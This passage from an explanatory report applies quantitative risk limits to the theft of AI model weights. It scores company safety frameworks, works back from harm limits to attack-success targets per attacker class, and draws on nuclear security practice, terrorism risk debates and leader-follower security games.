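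Limits on accidents that kill many people at once vary far more. For 1,000 deaths, the survey found acceptable likelihoods ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, a factor of 100,000. Part of the gap may come from differences in scope, since a country with many tunnels needs a stricter limit for each tunnel than for all of them together. Even so, a developer could find a precedent for almost any limit in that range.

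Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Some looked at the risks people already accept in common activities such as driving. Few systematically compared costs and benefits, though maritime regulators came close. They used aviation's safety record and revenues to work out how much benefit should accompany each expected death, then applied that ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues suspect that AI may need its own cost-benefit comparison because no other industry offers similar benefits. Measuring those benefits by company revenue would leave out many of them, such as fundamental scientific advances.

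### Using a limit directly or indirectly

A company can use a risk limit directly, as companies in most other industries do. It estimates the risk of a planned activity, compares it with the limit, adds safety measures if the risk is too high, and repeats the process. Koessler and colleagues suggest that, instead of ending the project, exceeding the limit could require the company to run further tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto.

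A company can also use the limit indirectly, to decide which model capabilities should trigger which safeguards. It models how a capability could lead to harm, finds the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and makes that level a threshold. Staff then only have to test whether a model has reached the threshold.

If security in the illustrative case stays as it is, with an annual theft probability of 21.3%, meeting the directors' limits would require the chance that a theft costs more than $100 billion to be at most 0.47%. For the present model it is 2.4%. The chance of a cost above $10 billion could be at most 4.7%, and above $1 billion at most 23.5%. The developer would set its capability threshold where a model first becomes dangerous enough to exceed any of these figures, and require stronger security for models beyond it. The main attraction of this approach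 is that testing a model's abilities is more reliable than estimating risk. But the threshold still depends on an estimate of very rare losses, so an error in that estimate would affect every later decision that used the threshold.

One argument for risk limits is that they concern harm itself, whereas a capability threshold may be triggered by an ability that turns out to be harmless. A company can also measure the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, so it is less likely to spend heavily on reducing one while accepting far more risk from the other. Koessler and colleagues concede that consistent risk estimates would achieve this without a limit, but a limit makes the company act on the estimates. A regulator can also set a limit and let companies find the cheapest or most effective ways to meet it, but the regulator then needs enough expertise to check their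 estimates and may have to produce its own.

The main argument against numerical risk limits is that current estimates are unreliable, partly because companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold intelligence about attackers. This division is a particular problem for weight theft, where a developer knows its own defences but may know little about how often a foreign state tries to breach them. Critics also say that a developer cannot foresee, or take responsibility for, everything people do with a general-purpose technology. Koessler and colleagues answer that regulators can specify which harms count, as courts do when they decide which consequences of an act a person is liable for.

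Risk limits also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. In the illustrative case, an analyst who halved both the number of attempts and the success probability for OC4 and OC5 would lower the annual theft probability from 21.3% to 8.6%, and outsiders would struggle to prove the new inputs wrong. Koessler and colleagues propose using more assessors, including external ones, and asking each to estimate only one step. For a biological attack, different people could estimate the steps of acquiring, producing and releasing the agent, so that no one controlled the final number. For weight theft, someone with access to intelligence could estimate the attempts while outside testers estimated the chance of success.

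The last objection is that people disagree deeply about how much a life is worth or how cautious to be. Koessler and colleagues accept this but point out that companies already make these choices implicitly whenever they decide to release a model.

### What AI companies have written

By the end of 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks, which are policies describing how they manage severe risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A score of 0% meant that a company did not mention the criterion, and 100% meant an exemplary commitment. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others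 reviewed it.

| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 17% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 39% |

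The scores measure published commitments, so a company's actual practices can be better or worse than its score suggests. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

Meta scored highest for defining a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Their frameworks describe severe outcomes, but none gives an acceptable probability for them. xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Meta names outcomes for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from fraud. No company documented how it chose its tolerance, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside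 guidance on it.

G42, a company that works closely with the government of the United Arab Emirates, comes close to stating a tolerance for weight theft. Its framework includes a level of protection at which it should be "highly unlikely" that malicious people or organisations, including state-sponsored ones, could obtain the weights. This specifies an event and the attackers, but no period, probability or degree of confidence. Despite these omissions, the SaferAI researchers gave G42 90% on their criterion for security targets expressed in words, the highest score of any company.

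Regulation does not yet require companies to be more precise. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for risk estimates, but these can be either probabilities or descriptions such as "moderate". The code also requires a safety margin for error and change, but companies often omit it.

The same paper criticises companies' reliance on capability thresholds, which mostly reflect whether harm is possible and often leave out other factors that affect its likelihood, such as the number of attackers. A company that uses only these thresholds has difficulty explaining why a given safeguard is strong enough. A model whose capabilities stay the same could still need different security against weight theft in two years if attackers' skills change.

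### Marginal risk and moving baselines

Some companies avoid an absolute limit by looking at marginal risk, the risk their model adds to a baseline. European transport regulation similarly requires new systems to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Koessler and colleagues also favour marginal risk for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, provided that companies state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

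AI companies do not agree on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists comparisons with human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's previous model and competitors' models. If the baseline rises with each release, every company can report a small increase while the total risk keeps growing, which the paper calls a "boiling frog" dynamic. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed for something like this. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer created dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the risk would be small.

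To extend the illustrative case, suppose that several developers hold equally dangerous models, each with an annual theft probability of 21.3%, that thefts are independent, and that only the first theft does new harm. The first developer adds 21.3 percentage points to the yearly chance that someone steals such a model. The fifth adds 8.2 points and the eighth only 4.0. The eighth developer would therefore meet a marginal limit of 4.1 points with the same security that fails the absolute limit today, even though the chance of at least one theft among the eight would be 85%. A marginal limit helps to judge what one developer's extra security would achieve, but it can't keep the total risk within a tolerance unless someone also limits the total.

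### Whether the science is too immature for numbers

Companies have defended leaving numbers out by arguing, in various ways, that the science can't support them yet. Cohere excludes several risks, including autonomous AI, because it considers studies of their likelihood "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Google DeepMind calls its thresholds for misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, "exploratory and intended for illustration only", and so sets no acceptance criteria for them. Meta says it hopes publishing its approach will encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits.

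SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that providers may score low on governance because they haven't adopted existing practices, while they may score low on risk analysis because they lack methods to adopt. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

This is a good reason not to decide whether a model goes ahead on an uncertain estimate alone, but a weaker reason for having no numerical tolerance. A tolerance states a preference, so directors can set one, such as at most a 0.1% yearly chance of losses above $100 billion, before anyone knows how large the chance is. Poor evidence about a risk does not show that the risk is small, so it does not by itself justify leaving the risk out, as Cohere does. The companies could reply that a limit nobody can apply reliably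 would achieve little, and that any exact figure would be hard to defend. Both points are fair, but outsiders would still learn more from a wide range than from "severe" or "highly unlikely".

Companies may also have legal reasons to stay vague. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. A violation would be easier to prove against a developer that published a limit of 4.1% than against one that published only a "very low appetite".

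## Working back from a harm limit to a target attack-success probability

The directors' tolerance curve in the illustrative case limits financial losses and allows an annual theft probability of at most 4.1%. Suppose they also limit the yearly probability of a catastrophe to 1 in 10,000, where a catastrophe is an attack that kills at least 1,000 people and would have failed without the stolen model. Security staff can't work to that figure directly, because they don't control what a thief does with the weights or how many people try to steal them. They can make each attempt less likely to succeed, so an analyst has to convert this limit into a maximum acceptable attack-success probability for each class of attacker.

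### From tolerated harm to tolerated theft

Let H be the tolerated yearly probability of a catastrophe and q the chance that a theft leads to one. If the annual theft probability is P, the yearly probability of a catastrophe is P × q. This must not exceed H, so:

P ≤ H/q

In the illustrative case, q is 1%. An analyst might get this figure by estimating a 20% chance that a copy ends up with a group that wants to kill on this scale, and a 5% chance that the group then succeeds because of the model. With H at 1 in 10,000, the annual theft probability can be at most 1%. The current theft probability of 21.3% implies a catastrophe probability of about 21 in 10,000 a year.

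The developer has to meet both the 1% limit and the 4.1% limit, so the stricter 1% limit governs. At 1%, the yearly chance of losing more than $100 billion would be about 0.024%, a quarter of what the tolerance curve allows. Allowing 4.1% would raise the yearly probability of a catastrophe to 4.1 in 10,000, four times what the directors accept.

Under the UK's rule for transporting dangerous substances, a 1 in 10,000 probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable, so an H of 1 in 10,000 is not especially cautious. If the directors chose the 1 in a million that the rule accepts, the annual theft probability could be at most 0.01%. The calculation also allocates all of H to theft. If the directors meant H to include catastrophes caused by paying customers who misuse the model, only part of H would be available for theft.

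### Dividing the allowance among attackers

The 1% covers all attackers together. It corresponds to a rate of 0.01005 thefts a year, which the analyst can round down to 0.01. If a class of attacker makes n attempts a year and receives a share w of the allowance, its highest acceptable attack-success probability s is:

s = (w × 0.01)/n

The following allocation gives a fifth of the allowance to OC3 and two-fifths to each of the state-level classes.

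| Attacker class (illustrative) | Attempts a year | Success probability today | Share of allowance | Thefts a year allowed | Highest success probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | 4 | 1% | 20% | 0.002 | 0.05% |
| OC4 | 1 | 10% | 40% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| OC5 | 0.2 | 50% | 40% | 0.004 | 2% |
| All classes | 5.2 | | 100% | 0.010 | |

An OC3 operation could succeed at most once in 2,000 attempts, an OC4 operation once in 250 and an OC5 operation once in 50. The developer would have to make OC3 operations 20 times less likely to succeed than they are now, and state operations 25 times less likely.

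The developer could also meet the limit by requiring the same success probability, 0.19%, for every class. The probability would then have to fall only fivefold for OC3 operations but 260-fold for OC5 operations. Stopping a top-priority state operation probably costs far more than stopping a criminal group, so this would be an expensive way to reach the same total. The cheapest allocation is the one at which an extra dollar spent on stopping any class of operation prevents the same expected number of thefts.

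The success probabilities cannot fall from OC3 to OC5, because operations in each category can do everything those in the category below can. An allocation that breaks this rule can still add up correctly, but it describes a system that could not exist. Suppose the analyst allowed OC5 a success probability of 0.1%, kept OC3 at 0.05% and gave the rest of the allowance to OC4, which could then succeed 0.78% of the time. A defence that stops 99.9% of OC5 operations would not let through 0.78% of OC4 ones.

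Even if the developer stopped every OC3 and OC4 operation, leaving the whole allowance for OC5, OC5's success probability could still be no higher than 5%.

These targets depend on the number of attempts. If OC5 attackers made one attempt a year instead of one every five years, the target success probability for their attacks would fall from 2% to 0.4%. RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. An analyst outside the intelligence services has little basis for judging what share of such a total would be aimed at one developer.

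The present success probabilities are no easier to find. RAND asked experts to score the feasibility of 38 kinds of attack from 1 to 5, but the scores are for a victim with the security of an average technology company. An attack also counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. An analyst therefore can't read the chance of a complete theft from the scores. The experts also agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers.

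### How far the target moves with q

Because q is in the denominator, a tenfold change in q moves every target tenfold in the opposite direction.

| Chance that a theft leads to a catastrophe (illustrative) | Limit on annual theft probability | OC3 target | OC4 target | OC5 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.5% | 4% | 20% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.05% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.04% | 0.2% |

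In the top row, the tolerance curve would now set the limit, because its 4.1% is stricter than the catastrophe limit. Dividing 4.1% in the same proportions gives targets of about 0.2%, 1.7% and 8.4%. The catastrophe limit is stricter than the tolerance curve whenever q is above about 0.24%.

Experts could plausibly disagree by a factor of ten or more about q, which depends on the model's abilities, who ends up with a copy and how well society can defend itself, for instance by detecting an outbreak early. For the same developer with the same tolerance, an analyst who puts q at 0.1% would set an OC5 target of 20%, while one who puts it at 10% would set a target of 0.2%. Better evidence about what a thief could do with the model may therefore change the requirement more than better evidence about the attackers.

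Instead of strengthening security, the developer could make a stolen copy less likely to cause a catastrophe, perhaps by leaving the most dangerous knowledge out of the training data. If it cut that likelihood by a factor of ten, every target probability in the table could be ten times higher.

Using a single q is also a simplification, because some thieves are more likely than others to cause a catastrophe with the stolen weights. Suppose that q is 4% for OC3 and 0.5% for the two state-level classes. To get the yearly probability of a catastrophe, multiply each class's yearly theft rate by its own q and add the results. With the allocation above, OC3 contributes 0.002 × 4%, or 0.8 in 10,000, and the two state-level classes together contribute 0.008 × 0.5%, or 0.4 in 10,000. The total of 1.2 in 10,000 exceeds H, although the overall theft rate is unchanged. The developer would have to reduce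 OC3's allowance.

### System effectiveness in nuclear security

Engineers who protect nuclear sites have long used a similar calculation. Jaeger, describing a method that the US laboratory Sandia was developing, writes the risk of an attack as:

R = Pa × (1 − Pe) × C

Pa is the likelihood of an attack, Pe is the effectiveness of the security system, meaning the chance that it defeats the attacker, and C is the consequence. The attack-success probability is therefore 1 − Pe. The targets in the illustrative case require a Pe of 99.95% against OC3, 99.6% against OC4 and 98% against OC5.

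Material for an international training course, Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), divides effectiveness into two parts. Guards first have to interrupt the attackers, which means arriving in sufficient numbers before the attackers have finished. They then have to neutralise them, by capturing or killing them or making them flee. Effectiveness is the product of the two probabilities:

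PE = PI × PN

The probability of interruption, PI, depends on whether and when an alarm sounds. A sensor counts towards PI only if it detects the intruder while the guards still have time to arrive. The last sensor on a route that meets this condition is the critical detection point.

In an invented example, the guards at a store of nuclear material need five minutes to respond. A thief has ten minutes of work left after crossing the fence, six after the door and two after the vault. The sensors at these points have detection probabilities of 50%, 80% and 90%. The vault alarm comes too late for the guards, so the door is the critical detection point and PI is 1 − (0.5 × 0.2), or 90%. If the guards win 80% of confrontations, PE is 72%. If engineers add an obstacle inside the vault, so that the thief has six minutes of work left after setting off the vault alarm, PI rises to 99% and PE to 79%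 without a new sensor or guard.

An attacker can choose among many routes, so the Sandia course rates a whole site by its effectiveness on the weakest route. That rule would be hard to meet for model weights, because RAND lists 38 kinds of attack, including software flaws, compromised suppliers and bribery. A developer that stops 99.9% of network intrusions would still miss a 99.6% target if bribing an employee worked one time in ten.

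The idea of delay also applies to weight theft, because a large file takes time to copy out of a data centre. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, projects a 10-terabyte model in April 2027. To steal it within two months, a thief would have to extract 5 terabytes a month, or about 15 megabits per second.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the transfer takes eight weeks, that defenders have a 20% chance of noticing it in any week, and that they then need one week to find and close the channel. They must notice within the first seven weeks, and the chance that they do is 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79%. If the developer restricts outgoing traffic so that the transfer takes 26 weeks, the chance rises to 99.6%. This assumes that the chance of noticing in one week is independent of what happened in earlier weeks. If the thief has found a channel that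 the defenders can't see, extra weeks help much less. An insider who carries the weights out on a storage device avoids the delay.

Estimating effectiveness is harder than the formula suggests, even for a building. To find PE for a route, analysts describe the attack in detail and simulate it. This was considered impractical for students in the Sandia course, so they were taught a shortcut described in its own slides as "now-discredited". Gordon and Wyss (2005), also at Sandia, describe PE as well understood in practice for physical security, and compare two methods for cases where computers operate the locks and sensors. Engineers can time how long it takes to cut through a door, but they have no comparable measurement for a software flaw that the defenders have not found.

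### Why regulators set a design basis threat

The likelihood of attack is harder to estimate than the other terms in the risk equation. Engineers can estimate failure rates for reactor parts because the parts fail often enough, but attacks on nuclear sites are rare, and attackers make choices that past frequencies don't predict. In a dispute over renewing the licences of two US nuclear plants, Catawba and McGuire, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused to consider terrorism. According to the campaign group WISE International, the NRC held that there was "no meaningful way" to postulate the probability of terrorists targeting a specific facility. *Empirical Risk Analysis Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure* warns that a best guess at the likelihood of an attack can lead to an exaggerated response or a false sense of security.

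Regulators therefore often leave out Pa and ask how a site would perform if attacked. To do this, they describe the attack in a design basis threat. The one for US nuclear power plants specifies the attackers' number, training, weapons and tactics, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the auditors of the US Congress. The NRC made it more demanding in April 2003, in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and later turned similar requirements into a general rule. That rule, NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), sets the level of security the NRC considers necessary for adequate protection of the public.

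The IAEA's draft guidance, *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2022), follows the same approach. The state decides what risk is acceptable and approves a national statement of the threat. Evaluators then either check the site against a list of required measures or use tests and simulations to find out whether it could defeat the attackers in the statement. Tests and simulations take more time and money, but a site can have every measure on the list and still fail to stop a capable attacker.

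RAND's security levels are much like design basis threats, since each one specifies a class of operation that the developer should be able to thwart. A regulator could require developers to thwart OC4 operations without estimating how many there are.

Frequency still affects the result. In the illustrative case, a developer that stopped every OC3 and OC4 operation but did nothing more about OC5 would have an annual theft probability of 9.5%, more than nine times the limit. A regulator who leaves OC5 out of the design basis threat has in effect decided that such operations are too rare, or too hard to stop, to include. Frequency also matters among the attackers that a rule covers. A rule that every covered operation must have a 98% chance of failing would suit OC5 in the illustrative case. For OC3, with four attempts a year, it would permit 0.08 thefts a year, eight times the allowance. A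 system that met this standard against OC5 would probably stop more than 98% of OC3 operations, but the rule would not require it to.

A design basis threat can also depend on the defender's resources. The NRC included only threats against which a plant's operator could reasonably be expected to defend. In a court challenge to the 2007 rule, Public Citizen argued that this weakened the legal standard of adequate protection. If a private company lacks the resources to defend against the most dangerous plausible attackers, they remain a threat even when the design basis threat omits them. A government could instead include them and supply the additional protection itself.

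Something similar happened at Anthropic in May 2025, when it changed the security standard it was about to apply to a new model. The standard no longer required protection against theft by employees who had any access to systems that process model weights. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt criticised Anthropic for quietly weakening the standard at the last minute so that it could meet its own requirements. Anthropic called the change minor, but Greenblatt doubted this because outsiders did not know what fraction of employees had such access. Anthropic has since replaced the policy.

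The US National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011) raised a broader objection. Congress had asked for advice on applying probabilistic risk assessment to the security of nuclear weapons sites, and the report advised against using it to design that security "at this time". It found no comprehensive analytical basis for defining the strategies an attacker might use or their probabilities of success. The objection therefore applies to attack-success probabilities as well as to the number of attacks, and a design basis threat avoids only the need to estimate the number of attacks. The report still recommended structured analysis of how defences depend on each other, and more creative attack scenarios.

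Other experts are more favourable to quantitative estimates. A later National Academies report concludes that methods combining scenarios, likelihoods and consequences can contribute useful insights, even though experts' estimates of terrorist attacks are subjective and can be very uncertain, and their lists of scenarios may be incomplete. Sandia National Laboratories (2025) proposes making PE the central measure of risk for commercial nuclear plants, and describes the NRC as moving consistently towards risk-based strategies.

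For weight theft, a reasonable compromise is to state the requirement as a success probability for each named class of attacker and publish the assumed number of attempts beside it. Security staff then have a fixed target, and anyone who thinks OC5 operations are five times as common as assumed can recalculate the target. Whether tests can show that a developer has reached a figure as low as 0.05% is a separate problem.

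### Targets proposed for model weights

Few people have published numerical targets for protecting weights. Dean adds a probability to RAND's scale by defining each weights security level as a 95% chance of defeating an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal a frontier model in under two months.

This target is weaker than it sounds because it covers only two months. If an attacker kept trying for two years, with an independent 5% chance of success in each two-month period, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The true figure could be lower if early failures showed that the defences were sound, or higher if the attacker learned from those failures. Even if every OC5 operation got only one two-month attempt, a 5% chance of success would use up the entire 1% allowance in the illustrative case.

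A commenter on the LessWrong post *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do* proposed a stricter target. The post set out a plan for the point at which AI speeds up AI research tenfold. The commenter objected that the plan underemphasised security, and that developers would by then need protection against states. They defined this as an 80–90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights in two years, which they considered roughly equal to RAND's SL5. They added that developers might soon afterwards need stronger security to resist an attack of unprecedented effort.

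Another commenter, jbash, who had worked in formal security, replied that no one would get even 80% protection for two years, "short of just not creating the target". Part of the disagreement arose because jbash had taken "top priority" to mean one of the Chinese state's three highest priorities overall, alongside its own survival, when the proposal meant one of its three most important cyberattacks of the year. After the clarification, jbash accepted that the proposal described a somewhat weaker attacker but still thought it unreasonable to expect to protect a file in use against that attacker for two years.

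jbash gave two reasons. RAND's recommended measures left out many standard espionage techniques, so they would not be enough. Companies would also refuse to adopt the measures, especially isolated networks and strict control of suppliers. In jbash's experience, organisations that learned what their desired level of assurance required tended to install an inadequate substitute and treat it as equivalent. These are separate claims, since the second concerns what companies are willing to do and a law could change that.

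Dean reports polls of security workshop participants that support part of this pessimism. In November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030. If "most likely" means at least 50% and the rate is constant, the yearly probability is at least 13% across all US companies. In the same poll, 17 of the 27 agreed that no company would successfully implement SL5 without legal pressure and government help. However, in a second poll in January 2025, ten participants gave a 41.5% chance that a data centre on the scale of OpenAI's planned Stargate cluster would meet SL5 standards before 2028. Both samples are small, and the participants may not be typical of security professionals.

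In Dean's forecast scenario, China steals the leading US company's best model in early 2027, but the company reaches the highest security level for model weights by December of that year with extensive government support. Dean adjusted the poll results towards faster progress to fit the scenario's assumptions about AI and government involvement, so the dates depend on those assumptions as well as on the poll.

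The forum target would still not satisfy the limits in the illustrative case. If OC5 attackers launched one operation every five years and 10–20% succeeded, they alone would cause 0.02 to 0.04 thefts a year, two to four times the allowance for all attackers. The directors would need better protection than the forum target, which jbash already considers unattainable. If jbash is right, the directors can't meet their limit through security. They would have to make the model less dangerous if stolen, accept a higher probability of catastrophe, or not train it.

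When another forum user asked what would work better, jbash leaned towards preparing for the consequences of theft, because security strong enough to prevent it would effectively shut a developer down and leave the field to less careful ones. In the formula, such preparation lowers q. jbash doubted that developers would do this either, because they would first have to admit that their defences would probably fail.

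## Attackers who adapt to the defence

The success targets of 0.05%, 0.4% and 2% for OC3, OC4 and OC5 assume that attackers make 5.2 attempts a year, however well the developer protects its model. Unlike hurricanes, which arrive just as often when roofs are stronger, thieves can study the defences, wait for a weakness, switch to an easier route or turn to another developer.

Attackers can greatly improve their chance of success just by waiting for the right moment. In the illustrative case, an OC4 operation has a 10% chance of success, but that could be an average over time. The chance might be 46% for a fifth of the year, when the developer's systems contain a flaw, and 1% for the rest. An attacker who checks for the flaw and strikes only when it is present would succeed 46% of the time, rather than the 10% expected from striking at a random moment. With the same single attempt a year, the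 annual theft probability rises from 21.3% to 45.1%.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes the general case, in which an attacker acts only on days when the chance of success is at least p. Patient attackers choose a high p, so they wait longer and succeed more often. An estimate of the attack-success probability is therefore incomplete until the analyst specifies how patient the attacker is. Against a patient attacker, the developer has to meet its 0.4% target even in its worst week, not just on average over the year.

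### The dispute over threat × vulnerability × consequence

The nuclear engineers' formula, R = Pa × (1 − Pe) × C, has the same form as one that US agencies used after 2001 to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. They multiplied threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) and consequence (the resulting loss). Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that this product can misdirect spending.

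The three terms can be correlated, because a more capable model attracts more thieves and also does more harm if stolen. Suppose the developer's model is equally likely to turn out very capable, with 0.40 thefts a year costing $29.8 billion each, or ordinary, with 0.08 thefts a year costing $1 billion each. The average rate is 0.24 and the average cost is $15.4 billion, as in the illustrative case, and their product is $3.7 billion a year. The true expected loss is $6.0 billion a year, because thefts are more frequent when each one costs more.

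Cox also objected that risks calculated this way can't be added together. For instance, if one thief could use either of two routes to the same weights, adding the risks of the two routes would count the same theft twice. A high score also doesn't show how much an extra dollar of protection would reduce the risk, and the numbers are subjective and ambiguous. His main concern was that analysts were assigning probabilities to the actions of intelligent opponents without modelling how those opponents pursue their goals.

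Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented records of two types of attack. The defender sees only the totals, while the attackers know which operations used elite members.

| Attackers | Type A: successes / attempts | Type B: successes / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 / 1,000 (50%) | 10 / 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 / 100 (5%) | 100 / 1,000 (10%) |
| Total, as the defender sees it | 505 / 1,100 (46%) | 110 / 1,011 (11%) |

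Type B is easier for both groups, but type A looks four times as likely to succeed in the totals, only because elite members have mostly used it. The defender relies on the totals and strengthens its protection against type A. If this pushes attackers towards type B, their success rate roughly doubles. A developer could make the same mistake with its own security records, where amateurs might account for nearly all the attempts on one route and states for nearly all those on another.

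Their other main example concerns what attackers learn before they act. An attack would have a 30% chance of success against city A and a 60% chance against city B, and a successful attack on an unprotected city would kill a million people. The defender can either protect one city, cutting the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both, cutting the deaths to 200,000 in either city. A conventional analysis recommends protecting B because it is the better target. But an attacker who could first find out whether the attack on B would work would turn to A whenever it was going to fail. Against that attacker, protecting B alone would save an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting both cities would save 576,000. If the attacker's research could change the odds only slightly, protecting B alone would still be right.

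*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defended the conventional approach. Brown and Cox quote it as calling expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". Ezell and colleagues held that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether it concerns terrorism, storms or machine failures. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they lack, and that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

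They also disagreed about whether experts can forecast attacks at all. Ezell pointed to a US military system for predicting crises, which had a standard of 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of that system which found that a naive model could nearly meet this standard by relying largely on what happened in the previous period. Such a model would miss the start of every new conflict. Similarly, a model that predicted no weight theft next year because there was none this year would miss the first theft.

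The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) took a position between the two. It accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a suitable breakdown of risk, but judged their simple product "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. Analysts can in principle estimate how each term depends on the others and still multiply them, but they can't as simply capture feedback, in which a decision that changes one term leads people to change another. For weight theft, an analyst can therefore keep the formula as long as they re-estimate the attempts and success probabilities for each defence under consideration. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, do something similar by letting the likelihood of each type of attack shift with security spending, according to how attractive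 the attack remains to the adversary.

### Leader and follower

Cox's preferred alternative was to predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choose the defence with that response in mind. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. In a security game of this kind:

1. The defender, as leader, commits to a plan for distributing its protection. The plan can be random, such as auditing one system on two days out of three.
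2. The attacker, as follower, learns the plan but not where the protection will be on a given day, and picks the route with the highest expected payoff.
3. The defender works out the attacker's choice under every possible plan and commits to the plan that leaves the least harm.

In a simple example, an attacker can reach a model's weights through the network or through an insider. The network route is worth 10 to the attacker and the insider route 5, perhaps because, without protection, a network attack always works and an insider approach works half the time. The defender has one unit of protection to divide between the two routes. An attack on a protected route gains nothing, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

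| Protection (illustrative) | Payoff from network | Payoff from insider | Attacker's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on network | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Half on each | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 2/3 on network, 1/3 on insider | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| All on insider | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Let c be the share of the time that protection is on the network. An attack there is worth 10 × (1 − c) to the attacker, and an attack through an insider is worth 5 × c, because the insider route is unprotected for that share of the time. The best split is c = 2/3, where the two are equal, because moving protection either way would make one route worth more and the attacker would choose it.

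If past attacks had divided evenly between the routes, a defender who expected that to continue would put all the protection on the network, because that plan has the lowest expected loss, 2.5. Once the attacker noticed and switched to the other route, the loss would rise to 5. The 2/3 and 1/3 split has a higher expected loss, 3.33, but it stays the same whatever the attacker does.

A third route worth 3 would need no protection, because the attacker can already get 3.33 elsewhere. If it were worth 4, the attacker would switch to it, and the defender would have to split its protection about 64%, 27% and 9% across the three routes, leaving the attacker with 3.64. Overlooking a minor route can therefore weaken an otherwise optimal plan. RAND groups its 38 kinds of attack on model weights into nine categories and warns that strong security against one category doesn't protect an organisation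 from the others.

This model leads to a requirement that caps the attacker's best option, which matches the Sandia course's rule of rating a site by its weakest route. Random coverage suits audits, searches and inspections, but an encrypted disk or a locked door protects all the time. For permanent controls like these, the split is therefore a division of money, and the calculation holds only if each extra dollar lowers the success probability by the same amount.

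### When an attack is not worth its cost

The attacker in this example always attacks. A real one might decide that no route is worth the expense. If s is the attack-success probability, V the value of the weights to the attacker and C the cost of the operation, an attacker who weighs only gains and costs will go ahead when:

s × V > C

If the weights are worth $10 billion to the attacker and an operation costs $100 million, the developer can deter it by keeping s below 1%. If the operation costs $10 million, s has to be below 0.1%.

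The relevant cost is the extra cost of attacking this developer. RAND points out that analysts often price an attack by the cost of its tools, for example $500,000 to buy or develop a way to take over a computer through the Chrome browser. But states routinely build such tools and use them many times, so the extra cost of another attack is far lower than the full cost. An estimate based on the full cost would overstate how much the developer's security deters attackers.

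The targets in the illustrative case came from a limit on harm, so they may not deter attackers. The next table compares them with the condition for deterrence, assuming that the weights are worth $10 billion to every attacker and that each operation costs RAND's rough upper limit for its class.

| Attacker class (illustrative) | Target success probability | Expected gain per operation | Cost | Deterred when success is below |
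|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | 0.05% | $5 million | $1 million | 0.01% |
| OC4 | 0.4% | $40 million | $10 million | 0.1% |
| OC5 | 2% | $200 million | $1 billion | 10% |

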